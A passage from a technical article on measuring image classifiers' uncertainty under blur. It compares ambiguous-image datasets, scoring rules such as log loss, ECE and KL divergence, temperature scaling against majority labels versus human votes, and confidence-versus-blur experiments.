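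In a blur experiment, the simplest way to detect disagreement that blur didn't cause is to have people label the sharp photographs (σ = 0) too. If they disagree about a husky's breed even in the sharp photograph, they probably don't know the breeds well enough, and the experimenter should merge some breeds or find labelers who know dogs. Subtracting the entropy at σ = 0 from the entropy at higher σ is less reliable, because people may become more careless as the images get harder.

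### Images built to be ambiguous

Ordinary test sets contain few ambiguous images. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) examined the 300 MNIST test digits on which a network had the highest predictive entropy and found only 18 that were potentially ambiguous. Many of the others were clear digits for which the entropy should have been low, and some hardly looked like digits.

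They therefore wrote AmbiGuess, a program that generates ambiguous images and labels them. It works on two classes at a time, such as 3 and 8, in the following steps:

1. It trains an autoencoder, which consists of one network that compresses each image to a point on a plane and another that turns points back into images.
2. Additional training pushes the 3s into one cluster on the plane and the 8s into another, with a gap between them.
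3. The program picks points in the gap and turns them into images, which tend to combine features of both digits. It favours areas where a small movement changes the image a lot, so that the results are varied.
4. A third network, the discriminator, scores how well each point fits each cluster. The program rescales the two scores to add up to one and uses them as the label distribution. Scores of 0.3 and 0.2, for example, become 60% and 40%.
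5. For the test set, the program keeps only images whose two probabilities differ by at most 0.25, so no label is more uneven than 62.5% to 37.5%.

Weiss and colleagues produced 10,000 ambiguous test images and 20,000 ambiguous training images for each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They checked the images using four types of network trained on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous images. On the ambiguous MNIST images, the networks' top class was correct 53% of the time, about what one would expect from a choice between two nearly equal classes. For 95% of the images, the two most probable classes were the two that the program had mixed. The figures for Fashion-MNIST were 51% and 87%.

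This check is weaker than it looks, because the networks had trained on thousands of images that the same program had generated and labelled. They could have learned to identify the two classes the program had mixed, even in images where a person wouldn't see both. When the networks trained only on ordinary digits, their two most probable classes matched the intended pair for 32% of the images. That could be because the images were unfamiliar or because the images didn't look like both digits.

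The networks' average predictive entropy on the ambiguous MNIST images was 1.22. A label split between two classes can't have an entropy above 1 bit (0.69 nats), so whichever unit the 1.22 is in, the networks gave noticeable probability to other digits. Either some images also resemble a third digit or the networks were too uncertain, and we can't tell which from the labels.

Weiss and colleagues also looked at 300 random images from each dataset themselves. They judged only a few of the digits to be bad, such as a clear 0 with a faint line inside it that the program had labelled as possibly a 1. The clothing images were less convincing, because few pairs of clothing types can realistically be confused and many of the images look like one item laid over another. They left an experiment with human participants to future work, so it is uncertain whether a label of 60% and 40% matches how people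 would vote.

Mukhoti and colleagues had already made a similar dataset, Ambiguous-MNIST, to test their own uncertainty measure. As Weiss and colleagues describe it, they generated a very large number of digits with an autoencoder and then filtered them with two techniques for predicting a network's mistakes. Weiss and colleagues object that this is circular, because a classifier may have an unfair advantage in the test if its uncertainty measure resembles one used to choose the images. They also report that 37% of the supposedly ambiguous images are labelled with only one class. They were promoting a rival dataset, but anyone can check that figure by counting the labels.

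Neither dataset is a good substitute for blurred images. A generated digit can be ambiguous because it has the strokes of both a 3 and an 8, whereas blur removes the strokes that would identify the digit. AmbiGuess also mixes only two classes at a time, while a heavily blurred photograph may have ten or more plausible classes. A classifier could therefore learn to recognise overlapping shapes and still be overconfident on blurred images.

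### Labels set by a rule

The simplest rule, which *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* used, moves probability from the original class to other classes as σ increases. Such labels cost nothing, and some researchers train classifiers on them. The labels soften at an arbitrary speed, but they have a more basic problem as a reference for testing.

Suppose a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog become identical smudges at some σ, and the rule leaves 60% of the probability on the original class. One smudge then gets a label of 60% cat and 40% dog, and the other gets the reverse. But a label distribution depends only on the image as shown, so identical images must have identical distributions. If the two classes are equally common, the correct label for both smudges is 50% cat and 50% dog. The rule uses information from the sharp photograph that isn't available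 to a classifier given only the blurred one. It also assigns every photograph the same uncertainty at a given σ, however clear the subject still is.

In *Hyper Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Composite Classification Uncertainty*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) use a rule that avoids the first problem. They blur some of the training and test images and replace each blurred image's label with a set of similar classes. For example, blurred huskies and blurred wolves all get the label {husky, wolf}, which means that the image shows one or the other. The sets come from the class hierarchies of existing datasets such as CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 broader groups. In the main experiments, the sets came from 10, 15 or 20 of these groups.

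Their network can answer with either a single class or a set. They scored each answer by dividing the number of classes it shared with the label by the number of distinct classes in the two combined. An answer of {husky, wolf} scores 1 if the label is the same set and 0.5 if the label is only "husky". On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, the network averaged 0.93 on the images for which it answered with a set. An ordinary network that listed every class above a probability threshold averaged 0.67. These figures are for the lightest blur and ten sets.

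That blur was probably too light to make a husky look like a wolf. The kernel was only 3 pixels wide, and even with equal weights its standard deviation would be about 0.8 pixels. For the widest kernel, at 7 pixels, the standard deviation can't exceed 2 pixels. A network could therefore score well by detecting that an image is slightly soft, recognising the animal as a husky or a wolf, and answering with the set of both labels, even if enough detail remained to tell the two apart.

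A set also doesn't include the probability of each class. Dividing the probability equally would turn {husky, wolf} into a label distribution, but this also assumes that the two are equally likely, and huskies may be far more common in the collection. Broader classes make more sense as a reference when people have first voted on the blurred images. If the votes at some σ are split among breeds but nearly everyone still chooses a dog, the image supports the label "dog".

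## Scoring a classifier's uncertainty against ambiguity

A score compares a classifier's probabilities with a reference answer. For a blurred photograph, the reference can be the sharp photograph's label, the majority label (the class that most people choose for the blurred version) or the full distribution of votes. The same prediction can score very well against one reference and very badly against another.

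### Scores against a single label

Log loss is the logarithmic penalty from the background section. If the classifier gives probability p_y to the label y, then

log loss = −log p_y

Log loss measures how much probability the classifier gave to the right answer. Logarithms below are natural unless stated otherwise, so the losses are in nats.

The Brier score measures how far all the probabilities are from the reference. With t equal to 1 for the label and 0 for every other class,

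Brier = Σₖ (pₖ − tₖ)²

A confident mistake costs at most 2 points, whereas log loss has no upper limit.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures whether confidence matches accuracy across groups of images. One sorts the predictions into M bins by confidence, often 15 of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

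Here nₘ is the number of images in bin m and N is the total. ECE can miss serious faults. The classifier in the earlier example had confidence 0.75 on each of 50 sharp photographs and 50 unrecognisable ones, and its ECE was zero. Its average log loss would be 0.56, compared with 0.35 for a classifier that was certain of the sharp photographs and gave even odds on the rest.

ECE is also unreliable on small test sets. In a bin of 20 images with confidence 0.6, the observed accuracy typically differs from 60% by about 9 percentage points through chance alone. Because ECE takes absolute values, these differences add up instead of cancelling, and even a perfectly calibrated classifier gets a bad score.

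Unlike ECE, log loss and the Brier score are strictly proper. This means that if labels are drawn at random from a label distribution, the average score is lowest only when the classifier predicts exactly that distribution. This does not hold for majority labels, because they are not random draws.

### A 60/40 image

Suppose 60% of people call a blurred image a cat and 40% call it a dog. One classifier gives cat a probability of 0.99 and dog 0.01, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Their log losses against the majority label, "cat", are −ln 0.99 = 0.010 and −ln 0.6 = 0.511, so the overconfident classifier scores much better.

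Cross-entropy replaces the single label with the label distribution π and averages the log loss over it:

H(π, p) = −Σₖ πₖ log pₖ

For the first classifier this is 0.6 × 0.010 + 0.4 × 4.605 = 1.848, and for the second it is 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 0.916 = 0.673, so the order has reversed.

Even the perfect prediction has a cross-entropy of 0.673, because that is the entropy of a 60/40 distribution. Subtracting it leaves the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the part of the loss that a better classifier could avoid:

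KL(π‖p) = H(π, p) − H(π) = Σₖ πₖ log(πₖ/pₖ)

One can also calculate the Brier score against the votes by setting t to the vote shares.

| Score | Reference | Prediction 0.99/0.01 | Prediction 0.6/0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Majority label | 0.010 | 0.511 |
| Brier | Majority label | 0.0002 | 0.32 |
| Cross-entropy | Label distribution | 1.848 | 0.673 |
| KL divergence | Label distribution | 1.175 | 0 |
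| Brier | Label distribution | 0.304 | 0 |

The choice of labels also reverses which classifier has the better ECE. On 100 images with votes split 60/40, both classifiers always name the majority class, so their accuracy against majority labels is 100%. The first has an ECE of 0.01 and the second an ECE of 0.40. If each image's label is instead drawn at random from its votes, accuracy falls to about 60%, and the first classifier's ECE becomes about 0.39 and the second's about zero.

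*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the problem on ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people voted on whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. On one part of the collection, an imaginary classifier that reproduced the vote shares exactly had an ECE of 0.25 against majority labels. The language model RoBERTa had a better (lower) ECE of 0.14, although its probabilities were much further from the vote shares.

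In a blur test, the inherited label doesn't have this fault, because it is in effect a random draw from the label distribution. If 100 indistinguishable blurred images came from 60 cats and 40 dogs, the average log loss against the inherited labels is 1.848 for a prediction of 0.99 cat and 0.01 dog, and 0.673 for 0.6 cat and 0.4 dog. These averages equal the cross-entropy between the 60/40 label distribution and each prediction.

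### Scores against individual images' votes

For individual images, Baan and colleagues propose the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the vote shares. It is 0.39 for the overconfident classifier on the 60/40 image, so 39% of the probability is on the wrong class, which is easier to interpret than 1.175 nats.

They describe this distance as a proper scoring rule, but it needs many votes per image. With one random vote from the 60/40 distribution, the expected distance is 0.402 for the overconfident prediction and 0.48 for the correct one, so the overconfident prediction again scores better. Cross-entropy and the Brier score rank the correct prediction higher on average, even with one vote.

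Cross-entropy has a different weakness, which is that a few mistaken votes can change it a lot. Suppose 50 of 51 people call an image a cat and one clicks "truck" by mistake. If a classifier gave "truck" a probability of one in a hundred million, that click would add 18.4/51 = 0.36 nats to its cross-entropy, more than half the entropy of an even split between two classes. The click would raise its Brier score by less than 0.001. If two classifiers rank differently under the two scores, the experimenter should check whether a few stray votes caused the difference.

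Baan and colleagues also subtract the entropy of the votes from the classifier's predictive entropy. The sign of the difference is useful, because a negative value means that the classifier is more certain than people were. But the difference is a poor score on its own, because it ignores which classes are involved. A classifier that gave 0.6 to dog and 0.4 to cat would get a perfect zero on the 60/40 image.

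### Scores that depend only on order

Rank correlation measures whether the classifier is least certain about the images that divide people most. One ranks the images by predictive entropy and again by vote entropy, giving tied images their average rank. Spearman's correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks r and s:

ρ = Σᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)² · Σᵢ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

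The rank correlation between a classifier's entropy and people's is 1 if both put the images in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. A classifier whose entropy was a tenth of people's on every image would have a correlation of 1 despite being badly overconfident.

Noise in the votes limits the correlation that any classifier can reach. If half the variance in measured vote entropy came from the small number of voters, even a classifier that predicted every true label distribution exactly would have a Pearson correlation of at most about 0.71 (√0.5).

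Weiss and colleagues introduced top-pair accuracy for their generated images of digits and clothes. It is the share of images for which the classifier's two most probable classes are the two in the label. This is stricter than top-2 accuracy, which requires only that one given label be among the top two. But top-pair accuracy ignores the size of the probabilities, so both predictions for the 60/40 image count as correct. It also makes sense only when exactly two classes are plausible, which limits it to moderate blur and pairs such as cat and dog.

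Error detection measures whether uncertainty is higher on wrong answers than on right ones. The usual score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

Even an ideal classifier can have a low AUROC when images are ambiguous. If every image is split 60/40 between two classes, the ideal classifier has the same confidence on all of them and its AUROC is 0.5. If half the images are clear and half are evenly split between two classes, all the errors and a third of the right answers come from the ambiguous half. The ideal AUROC is then 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.5, or 0.83. A fall in AUROC as σ increases therefore does not necessarily mean the classifier is at fault.

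Weiss and colleagues used AUROC differently, to test whether 16 measures of uncertainty could tell ordinary images from ambiguous ones after the networks had been trained on both. On MNIST, predictive entropy scored 0.97 at this task, but only 0.78 at telling ordinary digits from distorted ones. A measure of how unusual the network's internal activity was did better on distorted digits (0.87) than on ambiguous ones (0.31). These scores don't measure whether the networks' probabilities were right.

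### Temperature scaling with majority labels

The standard repair for an overconfident classifier is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed in their 2017 calibration paper. It divides every score by one number, the temperature T, before applying softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. Neither changes how the classes rank, so accuracy stays the same. Researchers choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on a held-out set of labelled images.

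*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this procedure sets the temperature too low when it is fitted to majority labels. Suppose a network always scores its top class 4.6 points above its only rival, which gives a confidence of 0.99. The top class matches the majority label on 95% of images but receives only 80% of individual votes. Fitting to majority labels gives T = 1.56 and a confidence of 0.95, while fitting to the votes gives T = 3.3 and a confidence of 0.80.

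Their proof considers a group of ambiguous images with the same majority class. It assumes that people choose this class with probability q below 1, and that the network gives it a probability above q on every image. The network's score against majority labels then keeps improving as its confidence in that class rises, while its score against the votes improves only until that confidence reaches about q.

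The same conclusion follows from a weaker assumption. Let β = 1/T. The log loss for a label y is −βz_y + log Σₖ exp(βzₖ), and the second term doesn't depend on the label. Averaged over the images, the loss against the votes is therefore

L_votes(β) = L_majority(β) + βD

where D is the average amount by which the majority class's score exceeds the vote-weighted average of all the scores. If D is positive, the extra term penalises large β, so the votes require a lower β and a higher temperature. The network doesn't have to be overconfident for this to hold. It only has to rank the classes roughly as people do.

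That condition could fail under heavy blur. A classifier trained on sharp images that answers "cat" for many different animals may give low scores to the classes that most people choose. D could then be negative, and fitting the temperature to majority labels would make it too high.

Tao and colleagues also argue that the remaining calibration error grows with the entropy of the votes. They assume that the majority's share falls as entropy rises, which is nearly always true, and that the network is about equally confident on clear and ambiguous images, which is a strong assumption. They claim that the result would hold even more firmly if the network were less confident on ambiguous images, but lower confidence would be closer to the vote share and so reduce the error. In their measurements, error rose steadily with vote entropy for the three combinations of dataset and network they plotted.

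Majority labels can be misleading. Tao and colleagues measured their effect on an artificial dataset with two clear groups of points and one ambiguous group with a 70/30 label distribution. Temperature scaling with majority labels reduced ECE from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against those labels, but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn at random from the true distributions.

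### What calibration with votes achieves

Tao and colleagues tested several alternatives with two networks, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They used CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 votes on the label of each CIFAR-10 test image. They fitted each method on 5,000 images and tested it on the other 5,000. To compute ECE, they drew one label per image from its votes and averaged the result over 100 repetitions.

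| Method | Labels used for fitting | ECE, ResNet-50 | ECE, ViT-B/16 | Cross-entropy, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | None | 4.97% | 4.99% | 0.692 |
| Temperature scaling | Majority labels | 4.29% | 4.48% | 0.363 |
| Temperature scaling | All votes | 1.51% | 0.85% | 0.293 |
| Temperature scaling | One random vote per image | 1.45% | 0.81% | 0.296 |
| Dirichlet-Soft | All votes | 1.25% | 0.72% | 0.271 |
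| Label-smooth temperature scaling | Softened majority labels | 1.57% | 2.37% | 0.293 |

For ResNet-50, majority labels gave a temperature of 2.03 and the votes gave 3.18. The error left by majority labels, a little over 4%, is close to the 4.56% of CIFAR-10H votes that disagree with the majority. A network that nearly always names the majority class with near certainty would be overconfident by about that much. (Tao and colleagues put agreement among the voters at about 80%, which doesn't fit the vote counts that Schmarje and colleagues report.)

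Dirichlet-Soft replaces each class's score with a weighted combination of all the scores plus a constant. For ten classes, this means fitting 110 numbers, whereas ordinary temperature scaling fits one. The extra flexibility helped only when the method was fitted to soft labels. When it was fitted to majority labels, its ECE on ResNet-50 was 4.46%, worse than that of temperature scaling.

One random vote per image worked as well as all 51 for fitting the temperature, because the expected log loss on a random vote equals the cross-entropy against the vote distribution. Individual votes are noisy, but thousands of them are enough to determine a single temperature precisely. Using one vote per image instead of all of them changed ECE by at most 0.6 percentage points across eight combinations of network and dataset. Four of the eight used skin photographs with simulated votes, because real votes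 for each image were not available.

The label that a blurred photograph inherits from its sharp original is equivalent to one random vote on that image. Fitting the temperature to these labels therefore targets the true label distributions. Collecting people's votes on the blurred images and fitting to the majority choices instead would make the calibration worse, because it would no longer target those distributions.

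Label-smooth temperature scaling needs only majority labels. It calculates the average gap between 1 and the network's probability for the majority label, then takes that much probability from each label and spreads it evenly over all the classes. This uses the network's uncertainty to estimate how much people disagree. The method reduced ECE by 77% in the best of the eight cases but by only 9% in the worst, where the network's uncertainty did not predict the votes well. It would be risky on blurred images, because a classifier trained on sharp images may be uncertain about an image that people classify easily.

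A low ECE also doesn't guarantee good probabilities. A method that adjusts the confidence with a step function had the lowest ECE on ResNet-50, at 0.72%. But its Brier score against the votes was 0.115, worse than the 0.112 of temperature scaling with majority labels.

No single temperature can correct a network's confidence on every image. If the network puts its top class 4.6 points ahead on both a clear image and one whose votes split 60/40, any temperature gives both the same confidence. When Baan and colleagues applied temperature scaling to RoBERTa, ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance from the votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling reduced the number of very bad predictions, but also the number of nearly perfect ones.

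### Whether classifiers are unsure about the same images as people

In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) tested eight networks from three families on CIFAR-10H and on FER+, a set of small greyscale photographs of faces. Up to ten people labelled each face with one of eight emotions. The researchers took networks pretrained on other images and fine-tuned them with a single label per image.

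*Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2025) tested six ways of estimating a network's uncertainty, using CIFAR-10H, CIFAR-N (the cheaply collected labels for CIFAR-10's training images) and ImageNet-16H, whose photographs have phase noise. The table leaves out one method, designed to estimate the network's lack of knowledge, which had correlations of 0.06 or less.

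| Study | Dataset | Votes per image | Type of correlation | Correlation with human entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and Pakrashi | FER+ | Up to 10 | Spearman | 0.41 to 0.55 |
| Singh and Pakrashi | CIFAR-10H | About 51 | Spearman | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| Mendes and colleagues | CIFAR-10H | About 51 | Pearson | 0.21 to 0.24 |
| Mendes and colleagues | ImageNet-16H | About 6 | Pearson | 0.30 to 0.35 |
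| Mendes and colleagues | CIFAR-N | 3 | Pearson | Under 0.01 |

Mendes and colleagues conclude that there is no clear correlation between human and model uncertainty, while Singh and Pakrashi call the correlation weak to moderate. Their numbers are similar on CIFAR-10H, where the two studies overlap, and Mendes and colleagues report statistically significant correlations on both CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H. Both sets of results are better described as a weak correlation than as no correlation, although a Pearson correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in human entropy.

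The differences between datasets are larger, and the votes can explain much of them. CIFAR-N has only three labels per image, and many of the errors look careless, so its label entropy is mostly noise that no classifier could predict. FER+ has many faces that people find hard to read. Most CIFAR-10H images are clear, so the dataset's ranking depends heavily on whether one or two people out of 51 happened to disagree.

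That also affects Singh and Pakrashi's finding that on 50.4% of CIFAR-10H images, all eight networks gave the same answer although people were not unanimous. One dissenting vote is enough to make an image count as not unanimous. If every image were perfectly clear and each of the 51 voters misclicked 2% of the time, 64% of images would still have at least one dissenting vote, the same share as in the real data. The real dissent is more concentrated on particular images than random misclicks would be, so some of the images are ambiguous, but far fewer than half.

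On 33.5% of FER+ faces, eight networks predicted the same emotion although people had disagreed. Misclicks can't explain this figure. If each of ten voters erred 2% of the time, people would disagree on only 18% of faces, but they disagreed on 72%.

Filtering by confidence removed only some of the disputed faces. Singh and Pakrashi kept the images on which the networks' average confidence exceeded 0.95, about half of FER+. The average vote entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.247 for the whole set and 0.156 for the images they kept.

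Combining the networks helped slightly. The average of their predictive entropies correlated with vote entropy at 0.57 on FER+ and 0.36 on CIFAR-10H. Counting how many networks disagreed did worse on CIFAR-10H, at 0.32, because all eight agreed on 83.5% of the images and the count could not rank those images against each other.

The ImageNet-16H correlation may overstate the agreement between people and networks, because the dataset contains each photograph at four noise levels. More noise makes both less certain, which creates a correlation even if they find different photographs hard. If human and model entropy were unrelated among images at the same noise level, but half the variance in each came from differences between levels, the correlation over all the images would still be 0.5. The correlation in a blur test should therefore be calculated separately at each σ.

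Singh and Pakrashi attribute the weak correlations to training on single labels, which give the network no information about how divided people were. Mendes and colleagues found that training on vote distributions raised the correlation to 0.34 on CIFAR-10H and 0.47 on ImageNet-16H. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) reports that it raised the correlation from 0.353 to 0.493 on the CIFAR-10H-Hard dataset. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) compares networks trained on people's probability estimates with networks trained only on each image's top class. Networks trained on the full estimates grew confident on the same images that people found clear, a pattern that largely disappeared when networks were trained on the top class alone.

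Singh and Pakrashi suggest that the correlation is higher on FER+ partly because its training labels are majority votes from several people. That seems less likely than the simpler explanation that FER+ has more faces that people label differently. A majority vote hides disagreement, whereas when one person labels each image, the labels vary between similar ambiguous images.

### Whether a classifier should match people

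For some tasks, such as naming the emotion in a photograph of a face, human judgement is the only reference available. If 60% of people see fear and 40% see surprise, a classifier can hardly do better than report that split. Baan and colleagues argue that a trustworthy classifier should predict the uncertainty in the human population, and that researchers should check this for each input as well as on average.

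Matching uncertainty to ambiguity also matters in practice, because systems often pass uncertain cases to a person for review. Singh and Pakrashi point out that nobody yet knows the right answers when a system is in use, so high confidence on images that people disagree about can do harm even if the classifier's top answer usually matches the majority's.

However, votes reflect more than an image's ambiguity. Mendes and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of human uncertainty can't separate ambiguity from people's lack of knowledge. Weiss and colleagues equate human ambiguity with true ambiguity only in simple domains that people know perfectly. A classifier fitted to CIFAR-10H votes will also fit the misclicks, which makes it less certain about clear images than it should be.

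People can also disagree without being unsure. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, asked five people whether a photograph supported a sentence, contradicted it or left it open, and how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 6. Average confidence was 5.4 when all five agreed and still 4.8 when they split three to two. Some of them evidently could see the picture but interpreted it or the sentence differently.

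A blurred photograph has a true subject, so matching people's answers is only a means of identifying it. Suppose people split 60/40 on each of 100 blurred images, and a classifier answers every time with confidence 0.99 and is right 99 times. Its log loss against the inherited labels is 0.056, which is very good, but its cross-entropy against the votes is at least 1.848, which is very poor. The classifier has used information that people missed, and making it match the votes would discard that information.

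Votes are still worth collecting, because inherited labels can't show which individual images are ambiguous. The experimenter should first check that the votes agree with the inherited labels on average. For example, about 70% of the images that 70% of people call "cat" should have the inherited label "cat". If the votes pass this check, a classifier whose probabilities differ widely from them is probably wrong. Otherwise, the experimenter should use the inherited labels to judge whether the classifier is overconfident.

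### Which scores to report at each blur level

Averaging over all blur levels would hide the level at which a classifier becomes overconfident. The results table should have a separate row for each σ, state the image size, and show the following scores side by side.

| Score | Reference | Result for an ideal classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and average confidence | Inherited labels | The two are equal |
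| Log loss | Inherited labels | The average entropy of the true label distributions |
| Cross-entropy and KL divergence | Votes | KL near zero if there are many votes |
| Average predictive entropy minus average vote entropy | Votes | Near zero |
| Spearman correlation of the two entropies | Votes | High, but limited by noise in the votes |

Average confidence minus accuracy shows how overconfident the classifier is overall. It needs no bins, so it is less sensitive to small samples than ECE. ECE is a useful addition with a few thousand images per blur level, but it should use inherited labels or random votes, never majority labels.

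Log loss against inherited labels normally rises with σ even for an ideal classifier, because the images become more ambiguous. Log loss can rank two classifiers at the same σ, but a rise from one σ to the next doesn't show that a classifier has become worse at estimating its own uncertainty. KL divergence removes the entropy of the votes, so it allows a fairer comparison between blur levels.

With few votes, KL divergence is too high even for a perfect classifier, by exactly the amount that the measured vote entropy is too low. This excess is the same for all classifiers scored on the same votes, so it doesn't change their ranking. To estimate a realistic score, one can set aside 20 votes per image and score each class's share of them as if these shares were a classifier's output, as Baan and colleagues did. If a class gets none of the 20 votes, the cross-entropy may be infinite, so total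 variation distance or the Brier score is better for this comparison.

The correlation is most useful at moderate blur. On sharp images nearly everyone agrees, and nearly all very heavily blurred images are equally hard to recognize, so in both cases there is little real variation in ambiguity to rank, and a correlation near zero isn't a sign of failure. At moderate blur, a classifier with the right average entropy but a correlation near zero is unsure about the wrong images, and changing the temperature is unlikely to correct that.

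Top-pair accuracy is worth adding if people's votes mostly fall on two classes, and AUROC is worth adding if the system will pass its least certain answers to a person. Resampling for confidence intervals should keep each photograph together with all its blurred versions, because a photograph that is hard at one σ is usually hard at the next.

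## Telling ambiguity from unfamiliarity as blur increases

An experimenter can find where a classifier becomes overconfident by testing it on the same photographs at a series of blur widths σ and plotting its accuracy and confidence against σ. These curves don't show why accuracy falls, because ambiguity and unfamiliarity both increase with blur. To separate the two, the experimenter also has to train a second classifier on blurred images.

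### Plotting confidence against blur width

The plot should show accuracy, average confidence and average predictive entropy from σ = 0 until accuracy is close to chance. Doubling σ at each step after the first nonzero value covers that range with few tests. Accuracy and confidence can share an axis, but entropy needs its own, from 0 to 3.32 bits for ten classes.

The table gives invented results for three classifiers with ten equally common classes. All three have the same accuracy but differ in confidence.

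| σ (224-pixel image) | Accuracy of all three | Confidence, first pattern | Confidence, second pattern | Confidence, third pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| 2 | 80% | 81% | 93% | 85% |
| 4 | 50% | 52% | 90% | 70% |
| 8 | 25% | 27% | 87% | 60% |
| 16 | 12% | 14% | 85% | 78% |

When confidence falls with accuracy, as in the first pattern, the classifier's average confidence is about right at every σ. The images may still be unambiguous, though. A classifier trained on sharp images could get half of the blurred ones right, with an average confidence of 52%, because it hasn't learned to handle blur, even if each image clearly belongs to one class.

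When confidence stays high, the gap between the two curves measures overconfidence. This gap is 62 percentage points at σ = 8 in the second pattern.

Confidence that falls and then rises again as blur increases is a fault one can detect without labels. An ideal classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy, which can't improve with heavier blur because blur never lowers the Bayes error. Apart from tiny rounding effects, its average confidence therefore never rises with σ, and its average entropy never falls. A rise from 60% to 78% means the confidence is wrong at at least one of the two blur levels, and here the accuracy curve shows it is wrong at both.

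Geirhos and colleagues saw this third pattern in ResNet-152, which became more certain again at strong blur. A likely cause is that heavily blurred photographs look much alike, so a network gives them similar class scores, and training on sharp images does not keep the scores of different classes close together. If so, most of the confident predictions should fall in the same few classes.

The entropy curve is most useful where it shows a change that the confidence curve doesn't. If entropy rises from one σ to the next while confidence stays level, the network is spreading the rest of its probability over more classes.

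The same average confidence can come from very different confidences on individual images. An average of 60% could mean 60% on every image, or 99% on just over half of them and 10% on the rest. A fourth curve showing the share of images with confidence above 90% helps distinguish such cases.

### Calibration at rising severity levels

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) established this kind of test in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained a ResNet-20 on undistorted CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-50 on undistorted ImageNet images. They then tested the networks on 16 types of distortion, including Gaussian blur, at five severity levels, which made 80 distorted test sets for each dataset.

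They compared an ordinary network with several ways of improving its probabilities:

- Temperature scaling, fitted on undistorted images.
- Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and averages the predictions over many runs.
- An ensemble, which averages ten networks trained from different random starting points.
- Variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight and averages over draws from those ranges.
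- Versions of dropout and variational inference that affect only the last layer.

Accuracy and calibration both got worse as severity rose, with every method tested. The table shows the median and upper quartile of the expected calibration error (ECE) across the 80 test sets for four methods.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
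| Ordinary network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling did well on undistorted and slightly distorted images, but its error rose sharply with severity, so a temperature that suits sharp images evidently doesn't suit badly distorted ones. Ensembles of ten networks held up best. Their extra capacity alone doesn't explain this, because doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no improvement at medium or high severity.

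Ambiguity doesn't excuse these errors. The test used inherited labels, against which a classifier with correct probabilities is calibrated at every severity level.

Krishnan and Tickoo (2020) broke the results down by severity in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, using predictions that Ovadia and colleagues released. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an ECE of 4.6% on undistorted images. Its average ECE over the 16 distortions rose to 9.8%, 13.9%, 18.3%, 23.6% and 31.5% at the five severity levels.

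None of these averages is specific to blur. At level 5, the ordinary network's ECE was below about 21% for a quarter of the distortions and above about 41% for another quarter. The distortions also affect entropy differently. Krishnan and Tickoo tested how well predictive entropy could tell distorted ImageNet photographs from undistorted ones. For the ordinary network at level 5, a photograph with Gaussian blur had higher entropy than an undistorted one in 93% of random pairs, compared with 71% for a change in brightness.

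That 93% is one of the few results for Gaussian blur alone, and it rules out the simplest form of the second pattern, in which a network doesn't react to blur at all. But this score depends only on the order of the entropies, so a network could score 100% and still be badly overconfident. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network scored 92% and ensembles scored 91%, although the ensembles were much better calibrated over the 16 distortions together.

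Ovadia and colleagues also looked at Gaussian blur separately. At level 3, ensembles and dropout were more accurate than the other methods on the images they classified with the most confidence. As the blur increased, larger ensembles had better Brier scores, but five networks gave most of the benefit.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) later repeated part of the test with 19 methods, again pooling all the distortions. On ImageNet, accuracy fell below 25% at level 5, but the networks' uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as on undistorted photographs. On CIFAR-10, this separation worsened as accuracy fell. Mucsányi and colleagues treat the decline as a lack of robustness. Ambiguity may explain part of it, because it can make right and wrong answers harder to separate even for an ideal classifier, and 32-pixel images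 have little detail to lose.

All these networks are ResNets or close relatives, and the ResNet design is about ten years old. The results show what can go wrong, but an experimenter would still have to measure the curves for a current classifier.

### Retraining at the same blur width

To find out how much accuracy a classifier lost to unfamiliarity, one can remove the unfamiliarity and see how much accuracy returns:

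1. Divide the photographs into training, validation and test sets, and train a classifier on the sharp training images.
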